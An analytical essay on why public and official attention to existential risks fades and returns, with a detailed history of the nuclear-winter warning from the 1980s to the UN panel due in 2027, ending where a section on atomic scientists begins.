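# Keeping warnings of existential risk on the agenda when governments change

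## Why attention to a catastrophic threat fades, and how to measure it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and uncontrolled artificial intelligence (AI). These dangers last for decades, while the governments that might reduce them change every few years and the news changes every few days. An advocate, meaning a person or group outside government who tries to get a threat noticed and acted on, therefore has to repeat the same warning in several political climates. A political climate is the mix of who holds office, what they are willing to hear, and which other problems compete for their time.

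In *How to Save the World*, a study of citizen campaigns on nuclear weapons, the sociologist David Meyer describes a march in August 2023 to the Y-12 complex at Oak Ridge, a plant that makes weapon components. Perhaps a couple of dozen people took part, in the same summer that a big-budget film about Robert Oppenheimer came out. Whether the nuclear issue was still alive that summer has no single answer, because public awareness of the warning, the organisations that promote it, and the policy they seek can each survive or die independently. The film raised awareness somewhat, and the local peace group still existed and marched, but policy did not change.

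Organisations and policies can outlast public attention. Veterans of the wartime bomb project founded what became the Federation of American Scientists in 1946, and the organisation has outlived by many decades the first wave of public concern, which lasted only a few years. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 kept part of a policy in force through long periods when few people thought about nuclear testing. A drop in news coverage may therefore have very little effect on a treaty, even if it reduces awareness.

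### Fatigue or reassurance

The best-known account of why public interest drops comes from the economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*. He was writing about pollution, at a time when American concern about the environment had changed much faster than the environment itself. His issue-attention cycle describes how interest in a problem rises suddenly and then declines, often with the problem unsolved. It has five stages:

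1. Before the public takes notice, the problem exists and some experts are already alarmed. Conditions are often worse at this point than they will be later.
2. A dramatic event brings alarmed discovery. With the alarm comes a euphoric confidence that society can fix the problem soon.
3. People learn what a real solution would cost, in money and in sacrifices by large groups that do well out of present arrangements.
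4. Interest declines. Some people are discouraged, some find the subject threatening and push it out of mind, and some are bored. Meanwhile another issue has reached its own moment of discovery.
5. The problem settles into a limbo of low attention with occasional revivals.

Downs thought that problems in this limbo still get more attention on average than problems the public has never discovered, and that the institutions and programmes a government created at the peak almost always persist. Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested this in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, using 2,071 cases between 1933 and 1982 in which the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organisation. In five policy areas, activity averaged 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it.

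The 66 percent figure is less reliable than it looks. The five areas leave out housing, which also peaked in the 1940s. By the article's own counts, housing had 16 changes in the 1930s and averaged about 16 a decade after the peak. The five areas include education, whose total activity peaked in the 1970s, with no later decade for comparison. Closing an office also counts as activity, although Peters and Hogwood found that new offices, too, tended to be more common after the peak than before it. The direction of the result supports Downs, but the 66 percent figure should not be applied to other cases.

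Downs confined the cycle to domestic problems with certain traits: only a minority suffers directly, the arrangements that cause the problem benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and the problem is not exciting, or no longer is. A nuclear war would harm more than a minority, but until one happens, almost nobody suffers from it and television has nothing to film. The cycle therefore ought to apply to existential risks, perhaps even more strongly, but this extrapolates from a theory about problems such as smog and poverty.

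Meyer objects to the idea that fatigue is inevitable, and names Downs as an example of that view. He argues that such explanations overlook the government's role. Mass concern declines when political institutions appear able to manage the problem, because huge protests then seem less necessary. Movements gather around simple demands that fit on a placard. Once officials open negotiations or soften their language, even if they haven't solved anything, simple demands become harder to write, and a coalition that agreed on "no" starts to disagree about the details.

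A government under pressure may make a partial concession, such as opening talks, setting up an office, or banning the most visible part of the dangerous activity. Both accounts predict that concern will fall afterwards, so the fall alone doesn't show which is right. If Downs is right, interest was already falling because people had seen the costs, and it would have fallen at about the same time without the concession. A later government that withdrew the concession could expect little trouble unless some new event occurred. If Meyer is right, concern should fall soon after the concession, a government that refuses everything should face a longer campaign, and withdrawing the concession should bring people back, especially if the government also shuts opponents out of decisions. Meyer sees this cycle in nuclear policy, where a break with earlier policy provokes mobilisation, officials restore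 something like the old position, and the protests subside.

Nuclear testing fits Meyer's version better. A large international movement preceded the 1963 treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere but not underground. The number of tests then rose. Fatigue with an unsolved problem would not by itself explain why attention faded when it did. On Meyer's account, arms control reassured the public and so helped protect the arms race from its critics. Still, this is one treaty, and Meyer interprets the history without counting cases. Peters and Hogwood point out that Downs never made clear whether people discover the costs before or after the government acts. If they discover them afterwards, the two accounts overlap a good deal, and boredom and reassurance may affect different people.

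The difference matters most to advocates when they have partly succeeded. Downs's cycle gives them a reason to accept any durable institution on offer, since public attention will fade anyway. In Meyer's account, the concession itself causes the public to lose interest, so its terms deserve closer scrutiny before advocates count it as a success.

### When a warning gets a hearing

Meyer attributes the start of campaigns to political opportunity, meaning the features of a political situation, such as splits among elites, that make a campaign's claims more or less likely to be heard. He holds that shifts in politics and policy explain more of the rise and fall of anti-nuclear movements than strategy and slogans do. In ordinary times, nuclear experts keep their disagreements private because each faction expects to be heard. When a faction starts losing badly, its members turn to the public for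 help. Meyer borrows this reasoning from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who observed that the losers in any political fight gain by bringing in new participants.

The hydrogen bomb, the MX missile and other new weapons have caused such splits. So have new findings about the danger, such as fallout from nuclear tests, and policy changes such as the failure of the SALT II arms treaty. Mass campaigns, including the nuclear freeze of the 1980s, have tended to follow. A government that forces out moderates may therefore help a protest movement more than a friendly government that includes them, though it will also do more damage while in power.

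A weakness of the theory is that anyone can find an opportunity behind a campaign that succeeded. Meyer concedes that scholars differ on how to define and measure political opportunities. But a split among experts is a more useful sign than a general sense that the mood has changed, because advocates can observe it at the time in resignations, open letters and rival testimony.

Meyer argues that effective movements are "opportunistic, inclusive, and abiding." An opportunistic movement adapts its claims and tactics to openings as they appear and, because nobody can reliably tell which openings are real, tries far more often than it succeeds. An inclusive coalition spans different kinds of people, beliefs and organisations, which also makes it more likely to split. An abiding movement keeps its organisation intact through years of little interest or even repression, a condition scholars call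 abeyance. Meyer adds that leaders must learn to claim victory for gains far more modest than their demands, which the most committed supporters usually dislike.

A threat can receive wide attention and still lead to no law or programme if no proposal is ready or no majority is willing to pass one. The political scientist John Kingdon described policymaking as three largely independent streams. The problem stream consists of conditions that officials have come to see as problems, often after a focusing event, which is a sudden, visible event that draws public and official attention. The policy stream consists of proposals, which specialists revise for years whether or not anyone has asked for them. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of administration, the national mood and pressure from organised interests. A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a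 ready proposal and political will coincide, so that a law or programme can pass.

### What an advocate can count

News volume is the easiest measure to collect and probably the one that most overstates attention. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that the number of Swedish articles about AI jumped after the chatbot ChatGPT appeared, but most of them contained no core argument about risk. Articles on short-term risks rose most, and those on long-term risk only modestly. An advocate who counted every article mentioning AI would have greatly overestimated the growth in attention to existential risk. Filtering for alarming language helps only somewhat, because such language can be vague. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that the share of articles with some danger-related framing rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent, but it also found more references to unspecified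 "AI risks", which tell readers little more than that somebody is worried.

Awareness, the share of people who have heard the warning, is a poor measure of attention to an old threat because it hardly changes. Nearly every adult knows that nuclear weapons exist, but Meyer begins by observing that it is astonishingly easy to forget about them.

Surveys of stated concern measure whether people think the threat is serious, and the results depend heavily on who is surveyed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who attended an event at Harvard University and answered questions before and after it. Beforehand, 93 percent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Afterwards 96 percent did, and strong agreement rose from 73 to 85 percent. The event may well have strengthened opinions, but it could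 not have converted many sceptics because few attended.

A representative sample solves that problem, but a larger one remains because people can worry about an issue without giving it priority. Salience is the weight people give an issue against others when they vote, report or legislate. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,103 US adults in late April 2026, and its chart *Money in politics, health care affordability rank as top national problems* shows that 39 percent called climate change a very big problem for the country. In the same month, Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, with no list to choose from, and 1 percent named the environment, pollution or climate change. The two results are compatible because Pew's respondents could rate every problem as very big, whereas Gallup's had to bring up an issue themselves.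 Gallup's question is closer to salience, so a politician deciding which issues she can safely ignore will look at its result.

By September 2026 "advancement of computers/technology" also stood at 1 percent, compared with 30 percent for the government and poor leadership and 31 percent for all economic problems combined. Month-to-month changes at that level are nearly meaningless. According to Gallup (2026), the July survey reached about 1,200 adults, so 1 percent is about twelve people, and the technology category was below half a percent that month. That category could also include both someone afraid of superintelligent AI and someone annoyed by self-checkout machines, while fear of nuclear war is probably counted under war. Peters and Hogwood add that the economy and foreign affairs can dominate the answers so much that people don't mention lesser issues they care about.

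The remaining measures concern government itself. Official staff and budgets show whether anyone is paid to think about the threat when the public does not. Meyer credits the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, a freestanding agency from 1961 until the State Department took it back at the end of the century, with keeping arms control on at least an internal agenda. But headcounts need checking against what the staff do. By Meyer's own account, officials also used arms control to manage domestic opposition, and a well-staffed office can serve that purpose too. Budgets also change for reasons unrelated to interest in the subject, such as when more people qualify for a benefit. Reorganisations may change an agency's structure without changing its work. Conversely, Peters and Hogwood describe how the Army Corps of Engineers considerably changed its approach to the environment with no significant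 change to its structure.

Champions are officials who push for action on the threat even when doing so hurts them politically. Counting them requires judging whether an action was politically harmful, which a speech to a friendly audience is not. The count alone also doesn't show each champion's position or party. One committee chair may matter more than ten backbenchers in the minority, and Meyer warns that in today's polarised politics support from one party is likely to generate opposition from the other. A rise in the number of champions could therefore be a bad sign if they all belong to one party.

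To measure the policy itself, which none of these numbers does, Meyer suggests looking at what governments build, spend and sign. The United States built fewer B-1 bombers, MX missiles and antiballistic missile systems than planners had proposed, and built them more slowly, partly because of campaigns to abolish them, an effect that opinion polls would not have shown.

The measures are more informative in pairs. If stated concern is high but salience is near zero, the public would approve of action but will not punish its absence. If news volume falls while staff and champions stay, the work may be continuing out of public view. A fall in news volume is more worrying when staff are also leaving.

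### A worked example of decay

How much of a burst of attention is left a few months later? The numbers here are invented, to show the mechanics. Suppose a threat normally gets 100 news stories a month. A focusing event adds a spike of 900 a month on top, and the spike has a half-life of one month, so that half of what remains disappears each month. With a baseline B, a spike S and a half-life h, coverage after t months is:

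B + S × (1/2)^(t/h)

After four months the spike has halved four times, from 900 to about 56, and coverage is about 156 stories a month. The table shows what happens when an advocate doubles one of the three quantities and leaves the other two unchanged. The last column is the total number of stories over four years, roughly one presidential term.

| Illustrative case | At the peak | After 1 month | After 4 months | After 12 months | Total over 4 years |
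|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline 100, spike 900, half-life 1 month | 1,000 | 550 | 156 | 100 | about 6,100 |
| Spike doubled to 1,800 | 1,900 | 1,000 | 213 | 100 | about 7,400 |
| Half-life doubled to 2 months | 1,000 | 736 | 325 | 114 | about 7,400 |
| Baseline doubled to 200 | 1,100 | 650 | 256 | 200 | about 10,900 |

Doubling the spike means coverage falls to each level exactly one month later than it otherwise would. Doubling the half-life adds the same number of stories in total, about 1,300, but spreads them over a longer period, which is more useful if a bill is due for a vote in the fourth month. Doubling the baseline adds fewer stories at first, but its total overtakes either of the others after about thirteen months and reaches 4,800 over a presidential term. The arithmetic treats all stories as equal, which they are not, and ignores what each doubling would cost.

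Real news coverage fades much faster than in the invented example, where 70 percent of the spike remains on day 15. In *Tracking the Temporal Dynamics of News Coverage of Catastrophic and Violent Events*, Lugos and Gruppi (2026) followed 126,602 articles collected around twelve US disasters and attacks. Coverage peaked around the fifth day and returned to baseline after about ten. The baseline is the ordinary daily rhythm of publication, so coverage was no longer bunched by then but had not necessarily stopped, and the study window closed after thirty days. In *When it Rains, it Pours*, Litterer, Jurgens and Card (2023) looked only at the biggest stories, 98 "media storms" in 2020 and 2021 that each lasted at least a week and received heavy coverage from at least five outlets. Even these had a mean duration of 15 days and a median of 11.

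Looser measures also suggest that attention fades quickly. *What Gets Media Attention and How Media Attention Evolves Over Time* (An and Kwak, 2017) counted how many days in a row a topic stayed among a country's top ten news topics, across 196 countries. The median was one day and the mean 2.38. Public interest lasts somewhat longer, at least for the largest stories. PRSA, the American public relations society, cites an analysis of Google searches in which the biggest events of 2018 held attention for seven days on average. With a half-life of one week, coverage in the example would fall to 156 stories a month after four weeks instead of four months.

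Comparing these figures takes care because "half-life" has more than one meaning. *The Half-Life of a Tweet* (2023) gives the usual definition of a news event's half-life as the time until half of its articles have appeared. This equals the half-life in the formula when a spike decays at a constant rate from its peak, but the two differ when the decay rate changes or a permanent baseline is included.

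The rate of decline does change over time. West, Leskovec and Potts (2021), in *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media*, tracked mentions of 2,362 public figures for a year after their deaths. A constant baseline plus a spike fitted the average curve very well, as in the example, but the spike shrank according to a power law, in proportion to t^(−1.34), with t in days. Under that law, the time the spike takes to halve is always about two thirds of the time already elapsed, which is less than a day at the start and about 20 days after a month. In the news, the spike fell below the baseline after 14 days and made up a quarter of all mentions by day 31. The constant half-life in the example therefore understates both how fast attention falls in the first weeks and how long the remainder lasts.

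The same data suggest that one great burst of publicity is unlikely to raise the baseline of attention for good. The median public figure got no meaningful long-term boost in the news after death, and only about 7 percent belonged to a group with a large and lasting rise. Dead celebrities are a poor stand-in for an unsolved danger, because Downs expected agencies to keep attention up after the peak, and no agency exists to keep a singer on the agenda. *Dynamics and Biases of Online Attention* (2016) found that the rate at which Wikipedia traffic about air crashes decayed in the first phase did not depend on the number of deaths.

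Some stories do come back. Of the 98 media storms, 13 peaked on or after day 15. Litterer and colleagues checked those by hand and found that eight had a climax that reporters could anticipate, such as a court case, an election or a bill moving through Congress. Coverage of the trial of Derek Chauvin, the Minneapolis police officer, peaked 48 days after the story broke, on the day of the verdict.

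## Nuclear winter: how a warning was stalled in the 1980s and returned

The warning about nuclear winter came back after roughly twenty years, and several of the scientists who revived it had worked on it the first time. There is also an unusually good record of how an unwilling government handles a warning, because Congress made the Pentagon answer in writing.

### The claim and its launch

Nuclear winter is the prediction that smoke from cities set alight by nuclear bombs would darken and chill the Earth until crops failed. Burning cities give off black, oily smoke, and the largest fires carry part of it above the weather, where rain cannot wash it out. There the soot absorbs sunlight, so less reaches the ground, which cools. The soot also warms the air around it, which helps keep it aloft, possibly for years. People would starve even in countries that no bomb had hit. Nuclear tests had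 released hundreds of megatons without any such cooling. In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, an essay from the winter of 1983–84, the astronomer Carl Sagan explained that this was because the tests took place one at a time over many years, above deserts, tundra and coral atolls that offered little to burn.

The social scientist Brian Martin (1988), in *Nuclear winter*, traces the idea to research on damage to the ozone layer. A Swedish environmental journal, *Ambio*, had asked the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen what a nuclear war would do to the atmosphere. In 1982 he and John Birks calculated the ozone damage and found little, because newer warheads were smaller. They then considered the smoke, and a quick calculation suggested that it could absorb a large share of the sunlight. Five American scientists, Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan, then estimated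 the cooling in a study named TTAPS after their initials. A companion paper by the ecologist Paul Ehrlich and colleagues raised the possibility of human extinction, which would make nuclear winter an existential risk.

Sagan announced the finding on 30 October 1983 in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers, almost eight weeks before the two papers appeared in *Science* on 23 December. A conference in Washington opened on 31 October, with a television link to scientists in Moscow. Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* puts *Parade*'s reach at more than 10 million Americans, while Martin gives a circulation of 30 million. Sagan also worked with a public relations firm, prepared a tour of college campuses and joined a televised discussion after *The Day After*, a drama about nuclear war. According to the historian William Knoblauch (2014),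 that broadcast alone took the warning to tens of millions of people.

Announcing the finding in *Parade* first made it easy for critics to say that it had sidestepped peer review. The charge was weak, since almost a hundred scientists had met in April to go over the results and *Science* had accepted the paper. Still, for nearly eight weeks most scientists had to judge the claim without reading the paper.

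In his essay, Sagan used the finding to call for the superpowers to cut their arsenals, then about 18,000 strategic warheads, to a small percentage of that size, below the level at which a war could set off the cooling. But the organisers of the Washington conference tried to keep policy out of the discussion so that it would not distract from the science. Martin reproduces an exchange in which the consumer advocate Ralph Nader asked whether a country that struck first would be inviting its own suicide. Sagan replied that this was a policy question he would rather not discuss at length. When pressed, he said that if "Nation A" attacked "Nation B", then Nation A had very probably killed itself. It was a fair answer, but it hardly kept science and policy apart, and his opponents would not overlook that.

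### Obstacles under the Reagan administration

The earliest resistance came from a government laboratory. Toon, Ackerman and Pollack worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, and according to Smithsonian magazine, NASA worried that political retaliation would cost it money. The magazine cites Sagan's biographer Keay Davidson, who described the centre's director, Clarence Syvertson, as evidently terrified of antagonising the Reagan administration. Pollack telephoned Sagan, who got Syvertson to drop his objections. This account relies on a biographer's reading of one man's fears and mentions no order from the White House. Syvertson seems to have guessed what his superiors would dislike and acted on the guess. A government does not have to order this kind of caution, which leaves few documents behind. The scientists overcame it because Sagan was famous and worked at Cornell University instead of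 NASA.

Sagan's fame also made the finding easier to attack. According to David Grinspoon, a planetary scientist who knew all five authors, Sagan was not a major contributor to the science, but the public associated nuclear winter with him alone. Anyone who found him irritating could discount the work of the other four. The columnist William F. Buckley Jr. joked that Sagan was arrogant enough to pass for Buckley himself. Edward Teller, the physicist who had championed the hydrogen bomb, called Sagan a "propagandizer". The historian Andrew Ross (2025) points out in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that Teller did not directly contradict the prediction of cooling. Teller argued instead that there were too many uncertainties to know, which is much easier to defend.

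Russell Seitz, a Harvard associate, went further and argued in *The National Interest* that the whole theory was politics presented as science. A version of his article ran in the *Wall Street Journal*. Turco answered that Seitz was a stock investment consultant dabbling in atmospheric physics. Martin found this inaccurate, since Seitz had a Harvard appointment and had published peer-reviewed research. The scientists had replied to a personal attack with a careless one of their own. It is hard to say how much this mattered. Congress still invited Sagan to debate nuclear winter in 1984, and Pope John Paul II invited him to discuss it, but the attacks gave officials a respectable reason to ignore what he said.

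In 1984 a small group of hawkish physicists and astronomers under Robert Jastrow founded the George C. Marshall Institute, a think tank that supported the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's plan to shoot down missiles in flight. Nuclear winter weakened the case for SDI, because a shield that let even a modest number of warheads through might not prevent the catastrophe. The institute pressed news organisations to "balance" critical pieces about SDI with favourable ones, and later used the same method against climate science. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, quoted in Smithsonian magazine, describe a lobby that attacked Sagan first and then science in general. The pressure described in the magazine concerned coverage of SDI. It plausibly reduced coverage of nuclear winter too, but the magazine gives no example.

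The Pentagon's answer was probably the most effective of these obstacles, because it accepted much of the warning. Congress had ordered the Secretary of Defense to review the science and to explain how he would work it into policy on weapons, arms control and civil defence. Caspar Weinberger (1985), in *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*, quoted the National Academy of Sciences at length. Its committee had found a clear possibility that a major war would severely affect much of the northern temperate zone. He did not dispute this. He then concluded that the basic elements of American policy "remain sound", by roughly the following steps:

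1. Climatic effects would make nuclear war even worse, so preventing it matters even more. Deterrence prevents it, so the possibility of such effects adds urgency to modernising the arsenal.
2. Newer weapons are more accurate and less powerful, so they should do less unwanted damage. A freeze on new weapons, which was the demand of the decade's main protest campaign, would stop this improvement.
3. Any arms reductions within reach would leave the consequences of a large war much the same. Even a single layer of missile defence might do more for the climate than any cuts the Soviet Union was likely to accept.

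This is an almost pure case of co-option. Weinberger took a finding that Sagan had offered as a reason for deep cuts in the arsenal and used it to argue for new missiles and SDI.

Parts of Weinberger's case were fair. The TTAPS model had only one dimension, height, so it could not represent the oceans, which would moderate the cold. A Pentagon-funded study of fires outside cities had found between 30 and almost 300 times less smoke than TTAPS assumed for comparable fires. Some people thought that nuclear winter would deter an attacker by itself, and Weinberger reasonably replied that nobody could be sure Soviet leaders believed in it. But he applied the uncertainty selectively. He held that scientists could not predict the effects even roughly, and concluded that this was too little knowledge to change any policy, yet he apparently considered it enough to recommend SDI. Congress had asked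 how the finding would change policy. He acknowledged that the government had adopted the measures he listed before anyone was studying the effects, and he named no policy that the finding had changed.

Other governments used nuclear winter in similar ways. According to Martin, the Australian government argued that Australians had nothing to gain by closing the American bases there, since nuclear winter would reach everyone.

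### The Soviet Union

In the last pages of his report, Weinberger accused Soviet scientists of borrowing an obsolete American climate model, feeding it worst-case numbers and using the results as propaganda. He had a motive to say so, but Martin, who did not, also thought that Soviet scientists stressed the worst effects even more than Western ones did.

The Soviet state was less receptive to the warning when its own citizens repeated it. Vladimir Brodsky, a member of the Moscow Trust Group, an independent peace group, demonstrated to publicise nuclear winter as a threat to both sides, and the authorities tried him for "aggravated hooliganism". He was still in prison in 1985, when International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, a joint organisation of Soviet and American doctors, received the Nobel Peace Prize. Knoblauch tells this story in a review of an article by the historian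 Paul Rubinson and endorses Rubinson's explanation. The warning was useful to the regime as an argument against American missiles, but it also applied to Soviet missiles, and the regime's silence about it at home suggested that it did not care about its people.

Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in March 1985, nonetheless took up the idea. Martin reports that scientists close to Gorbachev seem to have used it to influence Soviet disarmament proposals. At a 1988 summit with Reagan, Gorbachev named Sagan as a major influence on ending proliferation. That compliment is weak evidence of what had moved the Soviet government several years earlier. Gorbachev also had a failing economy and strong reason to spend less on weapons, so nuclear winter may have given him an argument for cuts he already wanted to make.

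### Why the warning faded

Perhaps nobody needed to stall the warning, because it was exaggerated and better models corrected it. This objection has considerable merit. Martin argues that TTAPS and the companion paper by Ehrlich and colleagues combined assumptions that favoured the worst case. TTAPS found severe cooling from a war of only 100 megatons, which many people took to mean 100 bombs on 100 cities. The scenario actually required 1,000 bombs and a vast number of burning cities, each of just the right size. A militarily realistic war of 100 megatons would probably have caused little cooling. The companion paper raised the possibility of extinction without explaining how the last survivors would die. Martin's counterexample is Tasmania, an island in the southern hemisphere with hydroelectric power, a modest population and many sheep.

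In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, who had been important in the early work, concluded that "nuclear autumn" was a better description than "nuclear winter". But Weinberger had set the warning aside more than a year earlier. At that time, the latest authoritative assessment, published by the National Academy three months before, had found a clear possibility of severe cooling. The early results he cited from three-dimensional models were mixed. They suggested that rain might remove much of the smoke, but also that smoke heated by the sun might rise and last longer. Milder results therefore cannot explain why the administration changed nothing in 1985.

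The danger was still serious under the milder results. Ross writes that large studies in the following years weakened the most extreme predictions of freezing but supported the general conclusion that a major war would be catastrophic for the climate. The government's own experts were worried too. The National Security Archive has published declassified files that include a Pentagon agency's 1984 briefing, which predicted "atmospheric trauma", and a 1988 interagency study, which projected severe disruption of food production and distribution.

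The better case for blaming Sagan concerns the years after 1986. In public he stressed the most extreme predictions, and he tied his demand for cuts to a threshold, a size of war above which the cooling would set in. An advocate can use such a threshold to tell governments how far to cut. When later researchers doubted that a sharp threshold existed, he could no longer support a specific number. People who had learned to expect freezing summers also heard "autumn" as a retraction, even though Thompson and Schneider denied that it was one. The new results would probably have been harder to present as a defeat if the public had understood the warning to be about failed harvests, which take far less cooling.

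Research funding is the least clear part of the story. The Pentagon's spending on the subject rose at first, from $400,000 in fiscal 1983 to $1.1 million in 1984, $1.5 million in 1985 and a planned $2.5 million in 1986, and the Department of Energy added about $2 million a year. For later years, Weinberger promised only "appropriate levels". His figures stop too early to show whether officials later cut the programme to suppress the research or because they lost interest. Ross favours loss of interest. In his account, the Cold War ended, the Soviet Union collapsed, new treaties reduced the arsenals, and many scientists and policymakers turned to other subjects for nearly two decades. That would be the reassurance that David Meyer describes in other nuclear campaigns, except that this time the danger of a large war really had fallen.

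### Whether it changed anything

Historians disagree about what the campaign achieved. Lawrence Badash, who wrote the most comprehensive history of it, concluded that nuclear winter was plausible science but did little to shape policy, and that the Reagan administration co-opted it. Rubinson argues that its influence was wider, because it let American and Soviet scientists challenge their governments' official version of the truth. He finds that it had a far greater effect in the Soviet Union than in the United States, and lists it among the causes of the Cold War's end, alongside human rights and glasnost.

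Much of this dispute is about what counts as an effect. Badash looked for changes in policy and Rubinson for changes in what people could argue, but they agree that US policy changed little. Knoblauch mostly sides with Rubinson but thinks he underrates Sagan's efforts to reach the general public. Scientists who still promote the theory tend to claim a much larger effect. The opinion paper *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far* credits the theory with helping to end the arms race and suggests that awareness of it has kept nuclear states from using their weapons. The second claim is nearly untestable and fits badly with how few people today say they know much about nuclear winter.

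### The return

Research resumed in 2007 without any campaign. Several of the scientists from the 1980s, with newer colleagues, modelled a war between India and Pakistan and found that it too could cool the planet harmfully, though not enough to be called a nuclear winter. They also found that the American and Russian arsenals, by then much smaller, could still cause cooling on the scale of the last ice age. A later study estimated that a war in South Asia would significantly reduce Chinese rice harvests for a decade. Ross notes that policymakers and the public paid little attention during the Obama years, when relations among the great powers were fairly calm. This changed around 2017, with the crisis over North Korea and a United Nations treaty banning nuclear weapons, whose supporters cited the climatic effects in its favour. Scientists at the American weapons laboratories then returned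 to the subject and, as in the 1980s, emphasised the uncertainties. Ross points to the laboratories' interest in new weapons, but grants that the uncertainties are real.

In *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control*, Paul Ingram (2023) tested how much of the warning the public had retained. His online survey for the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk covered 3,000 people, half in the United Kingdom and half in the United States. In each country, 750 people first rated their own knowledge of nuclear winter and then looked for one minute at two graphics about its effects. The other 750 skipped this part. Everyone then read invented news reports in which Russia detonated three Hiroshima-sized weapons over Ukraine, and rated several possible responses, including a nuclear strike on Russia.

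Few people claimed to know much about nuclear winter. In Britain, 3.2 percent reported a good understanding from recent media or culture and 1.6 percent from recent academic studies. In the United States, the figures were 7.5 and 5.2 percent. More people remembered the debate of the 1980s, 5.4 percent in Britain and 9.1 percent in the United States, so a campaign from four decades earlier was still better known than the newer and better research. These percentages exclude people who had only heard the term, who may be far more numerous.

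The minute with the graphics went together with lower support for nuclear retaliation:

| People who supported a nuclear strike on Russia | Without the graphics | With the graphics |
|---|---|---|
| UK, all respondents | 157 of 750 (21%) | 135 of 750 (18%) |
| US, all respondents | 158 of 750 (21%) | 131 of 750 (17%) |
| UK Conservative voters | 38 (33%) | 27 (22%) |
| US Democratic voters | 96 (25%) | 66 (16%) |

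Ingram reports the overall effect as a drop of 16 percent in the United States and 13 percent in Britain. Those are relative figures, equivalent to drops of only 3.6 and 2.9 percentage points. He also describes all his results as statistically significant at the 95 percent level, but on these counts the overall effect reaches that level only when the two countries are combined.

Ingram emphasises the drop of about a third among voters for the parties then in government. In the American sample, however, there were 30 fewer supporters among Democratic voters but only 27 fewer overall, so there were slightly more among everyone else. That could be chance. If it isn't, the graphics persuaded only Democratic voters, which would be a problem for a warning that has to survive changes of government. Ingram also measured support within minutes of the exposure, so we can't tell how much of the effect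 would remain after a month.

Congress returned to the subject before the public did. In 2021 it ordered a study of the environmental effects of nuclear war from the National Academies, which include the academy Weinberger had quoted. The study ran late and appeared on 25 June 2025, after the presidency had changed hands again. Ross says that the new administration was then suppressing climate reports that Congress had also required. A legal mandate evidently does not guarantee publication, but an outside body wrote and released this study.

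The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) traces the effects of a nuclear war through six stages: how the weapons are used, what burns, how high the smoke rises and where it goes, how the climate responds, what happens to ecosystems, and what happens to societies and economies. The committee found major uncertainties at every stage and recommended that federal agencies support projects to compare the models systematically. According to Ross, it largely avoided ranking the rival studies. Existing studies mostly agree that a large volume of soot in the upper atmosphere would cause substantial global cooling, but they disagree about whether that much soot would get there.

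The academy's 1984 committee had listed much the same unknowns, including how much smoke large fires produce, how high it starts and how quickly rain removes it. Climate models have improved greatly since then, but how much smoke to put into them is still disputed. Weinberger relied on this uncertainty, and a future defence secretary who wanted to repeat his argument could cite the new report nearly as easily as Weinberger cited the old one.

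The last broad United Nations study of the subject dated from 1988. Princeton University's Program on Science and Global Security began seeking a new one in 2015, according to Inter Press Service's *A High-Level Panel of Scientists to Review Deadly Threats from Nuclear Weapons* (2025). The scientific advisers to the ban treaty also recommended one in 2023, and the General Assembly voted to set up a panel on 24 December 2024. The effort took nine years and did not need a mass movement, a celebrity or the support of the nuclear powers. China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote in favour, and the United States abstained.

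The Secretary-General appointed the panel's 21 members in July 2025. Their mandate, set out on the UN disarmament office's page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* (UNODA), covers effects on the climate, public health, farming and the world economy from days to decades after a war. The panel held a public consultation in New York on 30 April 2026, which Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026) describes, and the UN scheduled a session in Geneva for that September. *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (November 2026), a collection of papers from Pugwash, a long-established network of scientists, treated the panel's work as still in progress. The panel's report is due in autumn 2027.

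At least one member described the result he hopes for at the panel's launch, two years before its report was due. Tomonaga, a doctor from Nagasaki who survived the bombing and is now one of the panel's deputy chairs, told reporters that the panel hoped to influence nuclear states by showing that a nuclear war would annihilate the human race, according to The Japan Times. His hope is understandable, but that claim goes beyond anything the National Academies found, and anyone who wants to dismiss the report in 2027 will be able to quote him.

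## Atomic scientists, climate science and pandemic preparedness under hostile governments

The Reagan administration mainly argued against the nuclear winter warning. Other governments have gone further and investigated the people who gave a warning, refused them passports, rewritten their reports or shut their offices. This has happened, to different degrees, to American atomic scientists after 1945, climate scientists in the United States and Canada since 2001, and the officials and researchers who prepare for pandemics. Attention to a danger also fades under friendly governments, so each case needs to be compared with a place or period without the hostility. If the warning faded there too, hostility was probably not the main reason.

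### What the atomic scientists won and lost

In the autumn of 1945, scientists from the Manhattan Project, which had built the atomic bomb, began to organise. The Federation of American Scientists had some 3,000 members at its height, according to the historian Lawrence Wittner's *Nuclear Protest Movements*. Its allies included the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, a small group of famous scientists led by Albert Einstein, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine edited by the chemist Eugene Rabinowitch. They wanted international control of nuclear weapons, and some of them wanted a world government to enforce it.

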